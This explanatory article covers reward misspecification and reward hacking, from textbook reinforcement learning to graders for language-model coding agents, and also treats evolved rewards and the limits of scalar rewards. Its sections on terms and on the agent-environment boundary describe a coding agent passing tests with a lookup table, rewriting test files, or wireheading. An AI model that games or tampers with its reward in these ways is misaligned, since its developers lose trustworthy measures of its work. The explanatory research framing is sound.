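# Reward misspecification and reward hacking when an agent's goal is an external scalar reward

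## How reward gives a learning agent its goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after it acts. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that behaviour that brought high rewards becomes more common. Nobody shows the agent the right action. Researchers have taught robots to walk this way, and since 2022 the method has become a standard part of how companies train the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

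In the basic setup, designers can tell the agent what the task is only through the reward, which is a single number. If the reward goes up for something slightly different from what they want, the agent learns to do that instead. Researchers call this mismatch reward misspecification. They call it reward hacking when an agent scores well through behaviour that fails at the intended task.

### A robot that collects cans

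In *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe a robot that roams an office looking for empty soda cans. The robot, which appears in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, has sensors, a gripper and a bin, and runs on a rechargeable battery.

The robot makes decisions at discrete time steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a description of its situation, the state $S_t$, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and enters a new state $S_{t+1}$, and the loop repeats. For this robot the state is only the battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the charge is low, go home and recharge. If the probabilities of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process, which most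 of the theory assumes.

Everything outside the agent counts as its environment, including a robot's own battery and arm. The reward calculation is also part of the environment, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

Each can earns the robot +1. Each time the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it, it gets −3. The rest of the time the reward is zero. What the agent tries to make large is the return, the total reward from now on. For a task with a natural end, such as a game, the return can be a plain sum. For a robot that works indefinitely a plain sum could grow without limit, so Sutton and Barto usually discount later rewards:

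$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a can that arrives on the next step counts for 1, and a can ten steps after that counts for about 0.35. A robot that finds one can per step forever has a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, later rewards count for more.

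A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. For example, an agent with a low battery might search with probability 0.1 and recharge with probability 0.9. Learning changes the policy to raise its expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The −3 penalty for needing a rescue gives the robot a reason to recharge. Suppose, for illustration, that a search finds two cans on average, but that a search on a low battery drains it half the time, in which case the robot finds nothing and needs a rescue. The average immediate reward for searching on a low battery is then ½ × 2 + ½ × (−3) = −0.5. Recharging gives a reward of 0 and always fills the battery, so it is better. If the designers forget the penalty, the same search averages +1, and since the rescuers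 recharge the battery anyway, going home is never the better choice. The robot then maximizes its reward by searching until its battery runs out and letting people carry it to the charger, which is not what its designers want.

Using a single number to represent an agent's goal relies on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, which says that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". (A scalar is a single number.) This is a strong claim, and theorists have since looked for goals that no such signal can express. Sutton and Barto defend it mainly by example. A robot learning to walk gets reward in proportion to its forward motion, and one learning to escape a maze gets −1 for every step it spends inside.

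In *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward the result, not the steps that usually lead to it. A chess program should get +1 for winning, −1 for losing and nothing for capturing pieces or controlling the centre. A program rewarded for captures might find a way to take pieces while losing the game. Designers can put knowledge of how to play well into the agent's initial policy instead.

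Rewarding only the result is not always enough, though, as one of the chapter's exercises shows. A designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and finds that the robot stops improving. The designer wanted a fast escape, but the robot gets the same return whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand.

### The same loop in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it first learns to do this by predicting the next token in large amounts of existing text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the loop differs for a language model. In the simplest version, the state is a prompt, the action is the model's whole answer, and a single reward for that answer ends the episode, so there are usually no later rewards to discount.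 The model itself is the policy. It starts out competent, unlike the can-collecting robot, and trainers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when it drifts far from its starting point.

With coding agents, episodes are long again, as in the classical setup. An agent fixing a bug reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the output, perhaps dozens of times, before it receives any reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a bug-fixing setup in which the reward for the whole episode is 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they do not.

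A grader is whatever produces the score. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to a service it is now winding down, describes training as a repeated cycle. The system samples several answers to the same prompt, runs the grader on each, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine what it does) to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports using large groups of answers to train NVIDIA's coding agents, with 64 attempts at each of 16 problems at a time. The rewards depend on whether the code compiles and passes unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of the code's behaviour.

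Many current methods, including the widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compare each attempt's reward with the average of its group. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts to fix a bug, and the 16 that pass the tests get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing one is 0.25 below. The update makes the tokens of passing attempts more likely and those of failing attempts less likely, roughly in proportion to these differences. If all 64 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. OpenAI warns that a model with no successes at a task cannot improve at it this way.

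The update uses only the score and the text of the attempt, not the reason the attempt scored well. A careful repair and a lucky trick that both score 1 are therefore reinforced equally. The score goes to the training algorithm, which changes the model's weights, so the model itself need not receive it as input.

Graders differ mostly in where their judgments come from. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model scores the agent's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for this approach in 2022. According to Lambert, it used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. A reward model can score things that no simple program can, such as whether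 an explanation is clear, but it only approximates people's judgments and makes errors of its own.

The newer approach replaces the reward model with a check that a program can run. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, gives unit tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics as typical examples, and lists as an advantage that such checks remove the subjectivity of human preferences. Whether a test passes doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, but people still choose the tests, and a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of. In practice, developers combine the approaches. DeepSeek trained its R1 model at large scale on checkable reasoning problems, then added a final stage that mixed such problems with reward models for general preferences.

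A separate language model can also do the marking. OpenAI's *Graders* recommends this for open-ended answers that code can't grade well, and shows how to combine several graders' scores into one number. In an example from OpenAI's fine-tuning guide, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half the score comes from an exact check of its verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and half from a language model's mark for the explanation. A wrong verdict with a perfect explanation scores 0.5, the same as a right verdict with a worthless explanation.

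OpenAI also advises developers to prefer a score that rises gradually as answers improve over a simple pass or fail, because the gradual score gives the learning algorithm more information. This is in tension with Sutton and Barto's advice about chess. Partial credit for a half-right answer is harmless if the answer really is half as good. But rewarding a step that usually leads to a right answer is like rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because the model can earn the reward without achieving the intended result. If designers reward only the result, however, all 64 attempts may score zero, leaving the algorithm no way to tell which were better.

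This training has grown very quickly. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI use their combined computing power. Reinforcement learning and other training after the initial text prediction rise from 5% of the total at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while initial training falls from 67% to 7%. The later figures are projections. Lambert estimates that current training uses around a million different environments and that big runs occupy more than 10,000 processors for weeks. At that scale, people can inspect only a sample of the graders and a much smaller sample of the attempts.

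### The terms, on one coding task

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a function that counts the days between two dates but gives wrong answers in leap years. Ten tests each call the function on one pair of dates and compare the result with the right answer. The program that runs the tests and turns their results into a score is the reward function. The score is the reward signal, which is 1 if all ten tests pass and 0 otherwise.

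The *true reward* is a hypothetical reward function that scores outcomes exactly as the designers intend. Here it would give 1 only to a repair that counts correctly for every pair of dates and breaks nothing else. Nobody has such a function, so designers train on a *proxy reward*, the reward function they use instead. In this task the proxy is the ten tests.

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true reward. A lookup table that holds the ten expected answers would pass the ten tests just as a correct function would, so the reward is misspecified even if every agent repairs the function honestly. A mismatch can also lower the reward for good answers. OpenAI mentions an exact-text check that penalizes a model for submitting "1" when the reference answer is "1.0".

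*Reward hacking*, also known as specification gaming, means getting a high proxy reward through unintended behaviour that does badly on the true reward. An agent that submits the lookup table passes all ten tests, but its function is useless for any other dates. OpenAI suggests detecting hacking of a language-model grader by comparing its marks with those of human experts, since a hacked grader gives high marks where the experts give low ones. The experts' marks are the best available substitute for the true reward, though experts can miss things too.

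*Reward tampering* is reward hacking that works by changing the reward function, its inputs or the signal it sends. The agent might rewrite the test file so that every test passes whatever the function returns, or replace a recorded 0 with a 1. An agent that uses the lookup table leaves the tests as written and exploits a gap in them, but an agent that tampers does not need a gap. In the extreme case, often called *wireheading*, the agent takes over the source of its reward and sets the signal as high as it will go, so its reward no longer depends on the dates.

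*Reward-seeking* describes why an agent acts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The resulting behaviour may be what the designers intended. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that notices it could hard-code the answers to the tests, reasons that some grader would probably catch this, and refrains. On the dates task, that model would repair the function properly, so it would seek reward without hacking it. Another agent might submit the lookup table only because earlier training had reinforced such tables. That would be reward hacking, but not reward-seeking, because the agent did not consider a grader. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that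 can vary with the setting, so the same model may reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary chat.

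## Why the reward is placed outside the agent

The can-collecting robot probably carries a sensor that detects a can dropping into its bin, and a chip that turns the detection into a +1. Both sit inside the robot's body, yet both count as part of the environment, just as its battery and arm do. The reason that Sutton and Barto give in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* takes them only a few sentences, and it is easier to examine in steps:

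1. The reward defines the task. Nothing else in the setup tells the agent which outcomes count as success.
2. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment.
3. An agent that could set its reward arbitrarily would have no task, because it could award itself the maximum whatever else it did.
4. So wherever there is a task, the reward calculation lies outside the agent.

The third step is only implicit in the chapter, but a small calculation supports it. Suppose the robot could choose any number up to 1 as its own reward at every step. With a discount rate of 0.9, its best possible return is 10, whether it collects cans or sits in a corner. Since every way of moving around the office has the same best return, the robot can't learn from reward to prefer one over another.

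The robot influences its reward whenever it finds a can, which is what the designers want. But it can't change the reward arbitrarily, because it can't choose the number directly in the way it chooses whether to search or wait.

Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent wherever they draw the boundary between agent and environment, and that boundary can move. In their driving example, the actions could be movements of the steering wheel and accelerator, twitches of the driver's muscles, or choices of destination, and each version puts different things inside the agent. One robot can even contain several agents, with one agent's decisions forming part of the situation another faces. In the chapter, they say much less about what remains inside the agent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticizes this imbalance in the field as a whole.

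The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of what the agent controls, regardless of what it knows. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent may know exactly how its reward works and still find the task hard, just as a person can understand a Rubik's cube and be unable to solve it. A coding agent that has read all ten date tests still has to write something that passes them. But it could submit a lookup table of the expected answers, so reward hacking is possible even when the agent cannot change how its reward is calculated.

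### What follows from an outside reward

If the agent can't supply the reward, someone or something else has to. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, observes that a person usually programs a function from states and actions to rewards, and argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if every new environment needs such a function first. Sutton and Barto call it critical that rewards "truly indicate what we want accomplished", but nothing in the loop checks whether they do. For example, the robot whose designers forgot to penalize a flat battery could not detect the omission.

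Placing the reward outside the agent puts it in the environment, which the agent acts on. The robot's bin sensor, for example, is a physical object in the same office as the cans. The function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. A +1 counts the same whether it came from a can or from the robot pressing the sensor with its gripper. Suppose that searching finds a can on one step in three and that pressing the sensor works every time. At a discount rate of 0.9, searching is worth about 3.3 and pressing is worth 10, so the best policy is to press.

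The textbook robot can't do this, because none of its three actions lets it press the sensor. But it is an assumption that the reward is beyond an agent's reach, and engineers have to make it true for each agent they build. This is much harder for an agent that can run any command on the computer that stores its test results. The boundary argument covers only the extreme case, where the agent sets its reward at will and the task disappears. In many less extreme cases, the agent has some unplanned influence on the reward and still has a task, but not the one its designers intended. Theorists have worked out formally when an agent gains from using such influence.

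### Reward inside an animal

An animal's reward arises in its own brain, which makes animals look like a counterexample. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) call the usual diagram, which puts the source of reward in the outside world, "seriously misleading" as a picture of animals, and they redraw it. In their version, the organism contains both a learning agent and an internal environment, and the reward comes from the internal environment (from the dopamine system, for example). All rewards are then internal to the organism but external to the part of it that learns.

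This keeps the boundary argument but moves the boundary inward. The brain may have a similar arrangement. The online essay *Reward Is Not Enough* suggests that the brainstem and hypothalamus, which it says calculate the brain's reward signals, do little or no learning. It argues that if they learned to maximize a signal they themselves produce, the resulting behaviour would not be adaptive. This applies the third step of the argument to neurons, but it is a conjecture about how the brain works, and the essay presents it tentatively.

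Something still has to determine which events the rat's brain rewards, and for Singh and colleagues that is evolution. They define the best reward function for an agent $A$ as the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of candidate reward functions, $h$ is the history of one simulated life in an environment drawn at random, and $F$ is a fitness function that scores the whole life. The agent learns from $r$ during its life and never observes $F$. The search over reward functions happens across lives.

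In one of their experiments, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which it is not hungry adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The obvious one, which pays for being fed and gives zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best one gave these rewards:

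| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

At the experiment's discount rate of 0.99, a constant reward is worth 100 times its size. Staying hungry and thirsty forever is therefore worth −5, and standing at the water forever, hungry but never thirsty, is worth −1. Only food brings a positive reward, so the agent learns to move back and forth between food and water. Every reward function that beat the best one indifferent to thirst included a penalty for thirst, and the best size for the penalty was 0.04. Some other reward functions made not being thirsty so rewarding that the agents drank well but ate too seldom. An agent rewarded only for not being thirsty would maximize its reward by drinking all its life, and its fitness would be zero.

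A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when people do something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, and reinforcement learning researchers call a reward intrinsic if it produces similar behaviour. In this experiment the food was in boxes, and in one version no food appeared until halfway through each life. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a slightly smaller penalty when a box was half-open than when it was closed. Agents with this reward opened boxes for 10,000 steps while doing so earned no fitness, and they had already learned how to get the food when it appeared.

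Singh and colleagues never set opening boxes as a task for the agent, but they specified the goal indirectly by writing the fitness function and keeping the reward function that scored best on it. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) uses no central score. Its simulated agents inherit a reward function from a parent, and births and deaths depend on individual agents' age and energy. Rewards that help a population grow should then spread without anyone ranking them. People still wrote the simulation's rules about food, energy and death, but in nature nobody writes such rules or specifies the reward. Even then, the learner gets its reward function from elsewhere and can't choose another.

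### Sweetness without sugar

Even a reward that evolved because it improved fitness can stop tracking fitness. Animals can't measure the energy in most foods before eating them, and a liking for sweet tastes partly makes up for this. Imagine a forager that chooses food by sweetness alone. On a made-up sweetness scale, a portion of leaves scores 1 and holds 20 calories, berries score 4 and hold 60, and honey scores 10 and holds 300. The order is the same by sweetness as by energy, so as long as these are the only foods around, the forager eats as well as if it could count calories.

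If the forager is also offered a can of diet cola, with a sweetness of 10 and about one calorie, it ranks the cola level with honey and above berries, even though its reward function hasn't changed. Singh and colleagues define a reward function as optimal for a particular distribution of environments, and none of the environments in which sweet taste evolved contained diet cola.

The example also fits the point about control and knowledge. A drink still tastes sweet to someone who has read on the label that it contains no sugar, because nobody can change how things taste by deciding to. But people could change the drink itself, and chemists found molecules that set off the same taste without the energy. The drinker's taste receptors work as they always have, so the drink is more like the lookup table than a rewritten test. A drug that acts directly on the brain's reward system is closer to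 tampering.

Real appetite has more checks than this forager has. The gut also sends signals, so a person who tried to live on diet cola would soon be very hungry. It is also unclear that anything has gone wrong when someone drinks it, since evolution has no intentions and the drinker may want exactly what the drink provides, sweetness without weight gain. In slides from 2026 on what reward corresponds to in people, de Font Reaulx describes two conflicting demands. Reward should be simple enough to match an innate signal, and it should also be what the person is trying to achieve. Sweetness meets the first demand much better than the second. A company that trains an agent, however, does have intentions, and the reward can fail to match them.

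### Giving an agent a different goal on purpose

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that designers should often deliberately give an agent a reward that differs from their own goal. They distinguish the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the internal reward, which the agent learns from. Most work treats the two as the same. If an agent has limits, such as a short planning horizon or poor senses, learning from a different reward can help it serve the designer's goal better.

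The simulated bird lives on a small grid with three corridors and eats worms that appear at the ends of the corridors. In one experiment, the bird can see a worm only when standing on it and doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The internal reward combines a term for eating with a bonus for doing things the bird has not done lately. The bonus is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. It is 0 if the bird did so on the previous step and 0.9 if it last did so ten steps ago.

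A bird rewarded only for eating, which was the designer's actual goal, ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate one every 167. The best internal reward put a weight of 0.989 on the novelty bonus and 0.147 on eating. A bird given this reward ate a worm about every 13 steps. A bird that didn't have the limits and kept track of where it had looked ate one about every 9 steps.

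This result is in tension with Sutton and Barto's advice to reward the outcome and leave the method to the agent, since a bonus for novelty rewards a method. The two are compatible if the advice assumes an agent that can find a good method by itself. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that internal rewards stop helping once an agent has no limits. In another experiment, they varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. The bonus helped at intermediate depths but made no difference at eight steps, which is enough to reach a worm from anywhere on the grid.

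Sorg and colleagues tuned the reward separately for each planning depth, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent becomes more capable but keeps the same reward. A more capable bird with the same weights might get more reward by moving around the grid than by eating efficiently, in which case the mismatch that helped the weaker agent would hurt the stronger one. The designer also has more work to do. Sorg and colleagues could find a good internal reward only because they had already specified the objective reward and could run simulated birds for long enough to count the worms they ate.

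### Preferences instead of reward

Active inference, a framework from neuroscience, sets out to do without reward altogether. An agent of this kind has a model of its environment and a built-in preference distribution, which assigns high probability to the states it "expects" to be in. To act, it compares possible sequences of actions and favours those whose predicted outcomes lie close to the preferred ones. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write this part of the calculation, which they call risk, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

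$$D_{KL}\big[\,Q(S_t \mid \pi)\,\|\,P^*(S_t)\,\big]$$

Here $Q$ is the agent's prediction of its state at time $t$ if it follows the action sequence $\pi$, and $P^*$ is the preference distribution. The agent minimizes its full expected free energy, which also includes terms that favour learning about the environment.

Suppose there are two places, and $P^*$ assigns probability 0.9 to the one with food and 0.1 to the other. A sequence certain to lead to food has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, and one certain to lead to the other place has a risk of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, so the agent chooses the food. However, a sequence that reaches the food nine times in ten has zero risk because it matches the preference exactly, whereas an agent rewarded for reaching food would always prefer the certain sequence.

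A person usually chooses the 0.9. Torresan and colleagues find that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify the preferences. This choice has large effects, as the choice of reward does. In their tests on a grid, agents with intermediate goals leading to the final one performed best but learned less about how the environment worked.

Many implementations avoid having to specify the agent's preferences by taking the reward from an existing reinforcement learning environment and treating a high reward as the observation the agent prefers. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) states the assumption behind this, that the log-probability of an observation equals the reward. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, go further and argue that expected free energy with its sign reversed can be treated as a value function, which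 estimates future return. They learn the preferences from expert behaviour, so the experts are the ones who specify them.

The boundary argument also applies to preferences. If an agent could rewrite $P^*$ at will to match whatever it predicted, the risk would be zero for every sequence of actions, so this part of the calculation would no longer favour any of them. The preferences are inside the agent's model, as the reward chip is inside the robot, but both have to be outside the agent's arbitrary control.

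In active inference, an agent can also learn its preferences from its own experience by a fixed rule. *Active inference* (2019) tests this in a simple game with a hole and a Frisbee, and reports that agents can become "hole-seeking or Frisbee-seeking". The designer chooses the learning rule but doesn't specify what the agent should seek. A designer who wants the agent to seek the Frisbee would still have to specify that preference.

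## Whether one number can express what people want

The designers of the can-collecting robot forgot the rescue penalty, but adding the −3 was enough to correct the reward function. A goal that no reward function could express would be a worse problem, because writing the reward more carefully wouldn't help. So there are two questions about any goal: whether some scalar reward expresses it, and whether people can find that reward and write it down. Under the reward hypothesis, such a reward always exists, but people may still be unable to specify it.

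A single number can easily express a goal that is just one policy, or way of behaving. Designers can give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise, which makes it the best policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) confirms that a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. But training seldom finds the best policy, so it also matters how the reward ranks the others. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small grid with a goal square and a fire. The instruction to reach the goal as fast as possible doesn't rank walking into the fire against standing still. The paper therefore treats a goal as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole sequences of states and actions.

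### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

The standard kind of reward, a Markov reward, depends only on the current step, meaning the state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel and colleagues prove that Markov rewards cannot express some goals. Their proof needs only two states and two actions.

Suppose a gardening robot alternates between a left and a right flower bed and plants one red or white tulip per visit. The owner wants the two beds in different colours and doesn't mind which is which. If the robot always plants the same colour in a given bed, it has four possible policies. The owner accepts red-white and white-red (left bed first) and rejects red-red and white-white.

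Let $l_R$ and $l_W$ be the rewards for planting red and white in the left bed, and $r_R$ and $r_W$ the rewards in the right bed. The robot visits both beds equally often, so for each pair of visits the red-white policy earns $l_R + r_W$, and so on. Both acceptable policies must earn more than both unacceptable ones, which requires among other things that

$$l_R + r_W > l_R + r_R$$

$$l_W + r_R > l_W + r_W$$

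Adding the two inequalities gives

$$l_R + l_W + r_R + r_W > l_R + l_W + r_R + r_W$$

This is impossible, because no number is greater than itself. The first inequality implies that white is the better colour for the right bed, while the second implies that red is. The two sides are still equal with discounting, which multiplies each bed's rewards by a fixed weight.

The alternating beds are one case of a more general problem. Any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, with the value rising at each change. If every acceptable policy is worth more than every unacceptable one, these changes can never turn an acceptable policy into an unacceptable one. Single changes must therefore connect all the acceptable policies. Getting from red-white to white-red takes two changes, and the policy in between is unacceptable because its beds match.

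To see how common such goals are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that expressed them, and the share of such sets tended to grow as the acceptable policies became less alike. People's real goals are presumably less scattered than random ones, so these shares are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment, which designers rarely have.

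### What memory repairs and what it costs

A reward can express the tulip goal once the state includes the colour of the last tulip. The robot can then earn 1 for planting a different colour from last time and 0 for planting the same one. Since it alternates between beds, it earns the most by alternating colours too, and each bed ends up with its own colour.

Including the last colour in the state makes the learning problem larger, because there are now four combinations of bed and last colour instead of two beds. If the goal depended on the last ten colours, there would be 1,024 times as many states as without memory. With the entire history in the state, the robot would never be in the same state twice, so it could learn only by generalizing from similar histories. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as one reason for focusing on Markov rewards.

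Another fix, which needs less memory, is to store only the parts of the history that the goal depends on. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar two-state problem to compare ways of specifying goals. It finds that a reward machine, a reward function with a small built-in memory, can produce a ranking that Markov rewards can't.

A language model that receives one score for a whole answer gets this memory automatically, because the grader can compare the answer's last line with its first. The tulip problem is therefore a bigger obstacle for a robot that receives a reward at every step than for a chatbot.

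### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries that select a history by chance. Four of their five axioms for these preferences come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and the fifth is new.

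| Axiom | What it requires | A goal it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Serving justice and mercy when nothing settles how they compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into A and B, in the same proportion, never changes which is better | Making as many deliveries as possible while average damage stays under a limit |
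| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting safety first so strictly that no gain justifies any added risk |
| Temporal γ-indifference | A first step can scale the difference between two futures by a factor from 0 to 1, and do nothing else to it | Planting two beds in different colours |

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five conditions. If they satisfy only the first four, a reward still exists, equal to the change in utility at each step. But it can depend on the entire history, so an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

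The fifth axiom is easier to understand from the equation that it makes possible:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $u$ is the utility of a history, $t$ is its first step, $h$ is the rest, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount that may vary from step to step. If two futures A and B both follow step $t$, the utilities of the resulting histories differ by $\gamma(t)$ times $u(A) - u(B)$. The gardener's client wants white next if the robot has just planted red in the left bed, and red next if it has just planted white. These preferences require $u(A) - u(B)$ to have opposite signs. Since $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, no reward and discount satisfy both.

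Independence rules out goals that sound much more ordinary than the tulips. Suppose a courier firm wants its robot to make as many deliveries as it can while averaging no more than one scratch a day. Driving carefully brings 4 deliveries and 1 scratch a day. Driving fast brings 10 deliveries and 2 scratches, which is over the limit, so the firm prefers careful driving. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the robot in the garage half the days. Careful driving then averages 2 deliveries and half a scratch a day, and fast driving averages 5 deliveries and 1 scratch. Both are within the limit, so the firm now prefers fast driving, even though the garage days are the same either way.

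No fixed penalty per scratch makes the coin toss between driving fast and staying in the only best policy. If each scratch subtracts the value of 5 deliveries, a fast day scores 10 − 10 = 0, a careful day −1 and a garage day 0. The coin toss is then among the best policies, but so is driving fast every day, which breaks the limit. With a smaller penalty the robot should always drive fast, and with a larger one it should never leave the garage. Memory doesn't help, because the limit applies to an average over possible days, which no single history contains.

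Researchers disagree about whether this counts against the reward or against the firm. Bowling and colleagues treat the axioms as a description of rational goals. They distinguish a person's goals from the behaviour meant to achieve them, in response to the objection that people often violate the axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that, because writing down a reward function forces the goal to obey the five axioms, designers should ask each time whether that is appropriate. They question completeness in particular, because it is hard to say what common measure someone should use to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. The disagreement is about what goals it is reasonable to have, which the mathematics can't settle.

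Two of the same researchers, Abel and Ho, have since moved further from treating reward as the goal itself. In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), they compare reward to a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning alone, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences. They also note that the theorem depends on how preferences between policies relate to preferences between outcomes. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better if, from some moment on, its outcomes are always preferable. Abel and Ho call this a natural choice but only one of many, so the theorem settles the hypothesis for one reading of it.

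### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate ask whether a scalar reward can express three kinds of goal that designers often have. They count a reward as expressing a goal only if it ranks every policy correctly.

A theorem shows that a single Markov reward can express a goal with several objectives only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of them. Suppose a cleaning robot serves two flats and can follow one of three policies, which give the tenants average cleanliness scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). A landlord who cares most about the worse-off tenant ranks (4, 4) first. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the balanced policy always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no weighting ranks the landlord's choice first. The theorem also rules out strict priorities among objectives and goals that count how many targets a policy meets,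 except in degenerate cases.

Aversion to risk is a different problem for a scalar reward. Many people would take a sure 5 over a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, which makes the sure 5 worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. For a single gamble, a designer can use these smaller numbers as the rewards. When rewards accumulate over many steps, however, the reward for the same event has to depend on the running total, which a Markov reward can't do. One extra unit raises the square root from 0 to 1 if the agent had nothing, but only from 3 to about 3.16 if it already had 9. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount rates of at least 0.5, the only way to transform the return without changing its ranking of all conceivable histories is to rescale it and add a constant.

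Giving the agent memory can solve this problem. Bowling and colleagues note that a larger state solves a similar case, in which the designer penalizes variance. Abel and Ho mention 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues in which the agent tracks what it has accumulated, so its goal can be to keep a total within some range.

The third kind concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. For example, a robot exploring a building might be instructed to always be able to return to the start, which doesn't require it to go back. Designers who know the building can penalize the robot for entering rooms with no way out, but those penalties will be wrong for the next building. Skalse and Abate prove that for any goal that really depends on what is possible, a suitable reward exists in each environment but no single reward works in all of them. This matters most for goals such as avoiding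 irreversible side effects, which people want a robot to respect in places its designers have never seen.

These limits apply to the standard setup, in which an agent maximizes the expected sum of a single Markov reward. Skalse and Abate list special reinforcement learning algorithms for all three kinds of goal, including some that maximize one reward while keeping another above a threshold.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

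*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities arise in the service of maximizing reward. For example, a squirrel that minimizes its hunger has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals about where they are. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, found new openings without any reward for openings. This claim is easy to confuse with the reward hypothesis, but a footnote in the paper separates it from the question of which goals rewards can represent.

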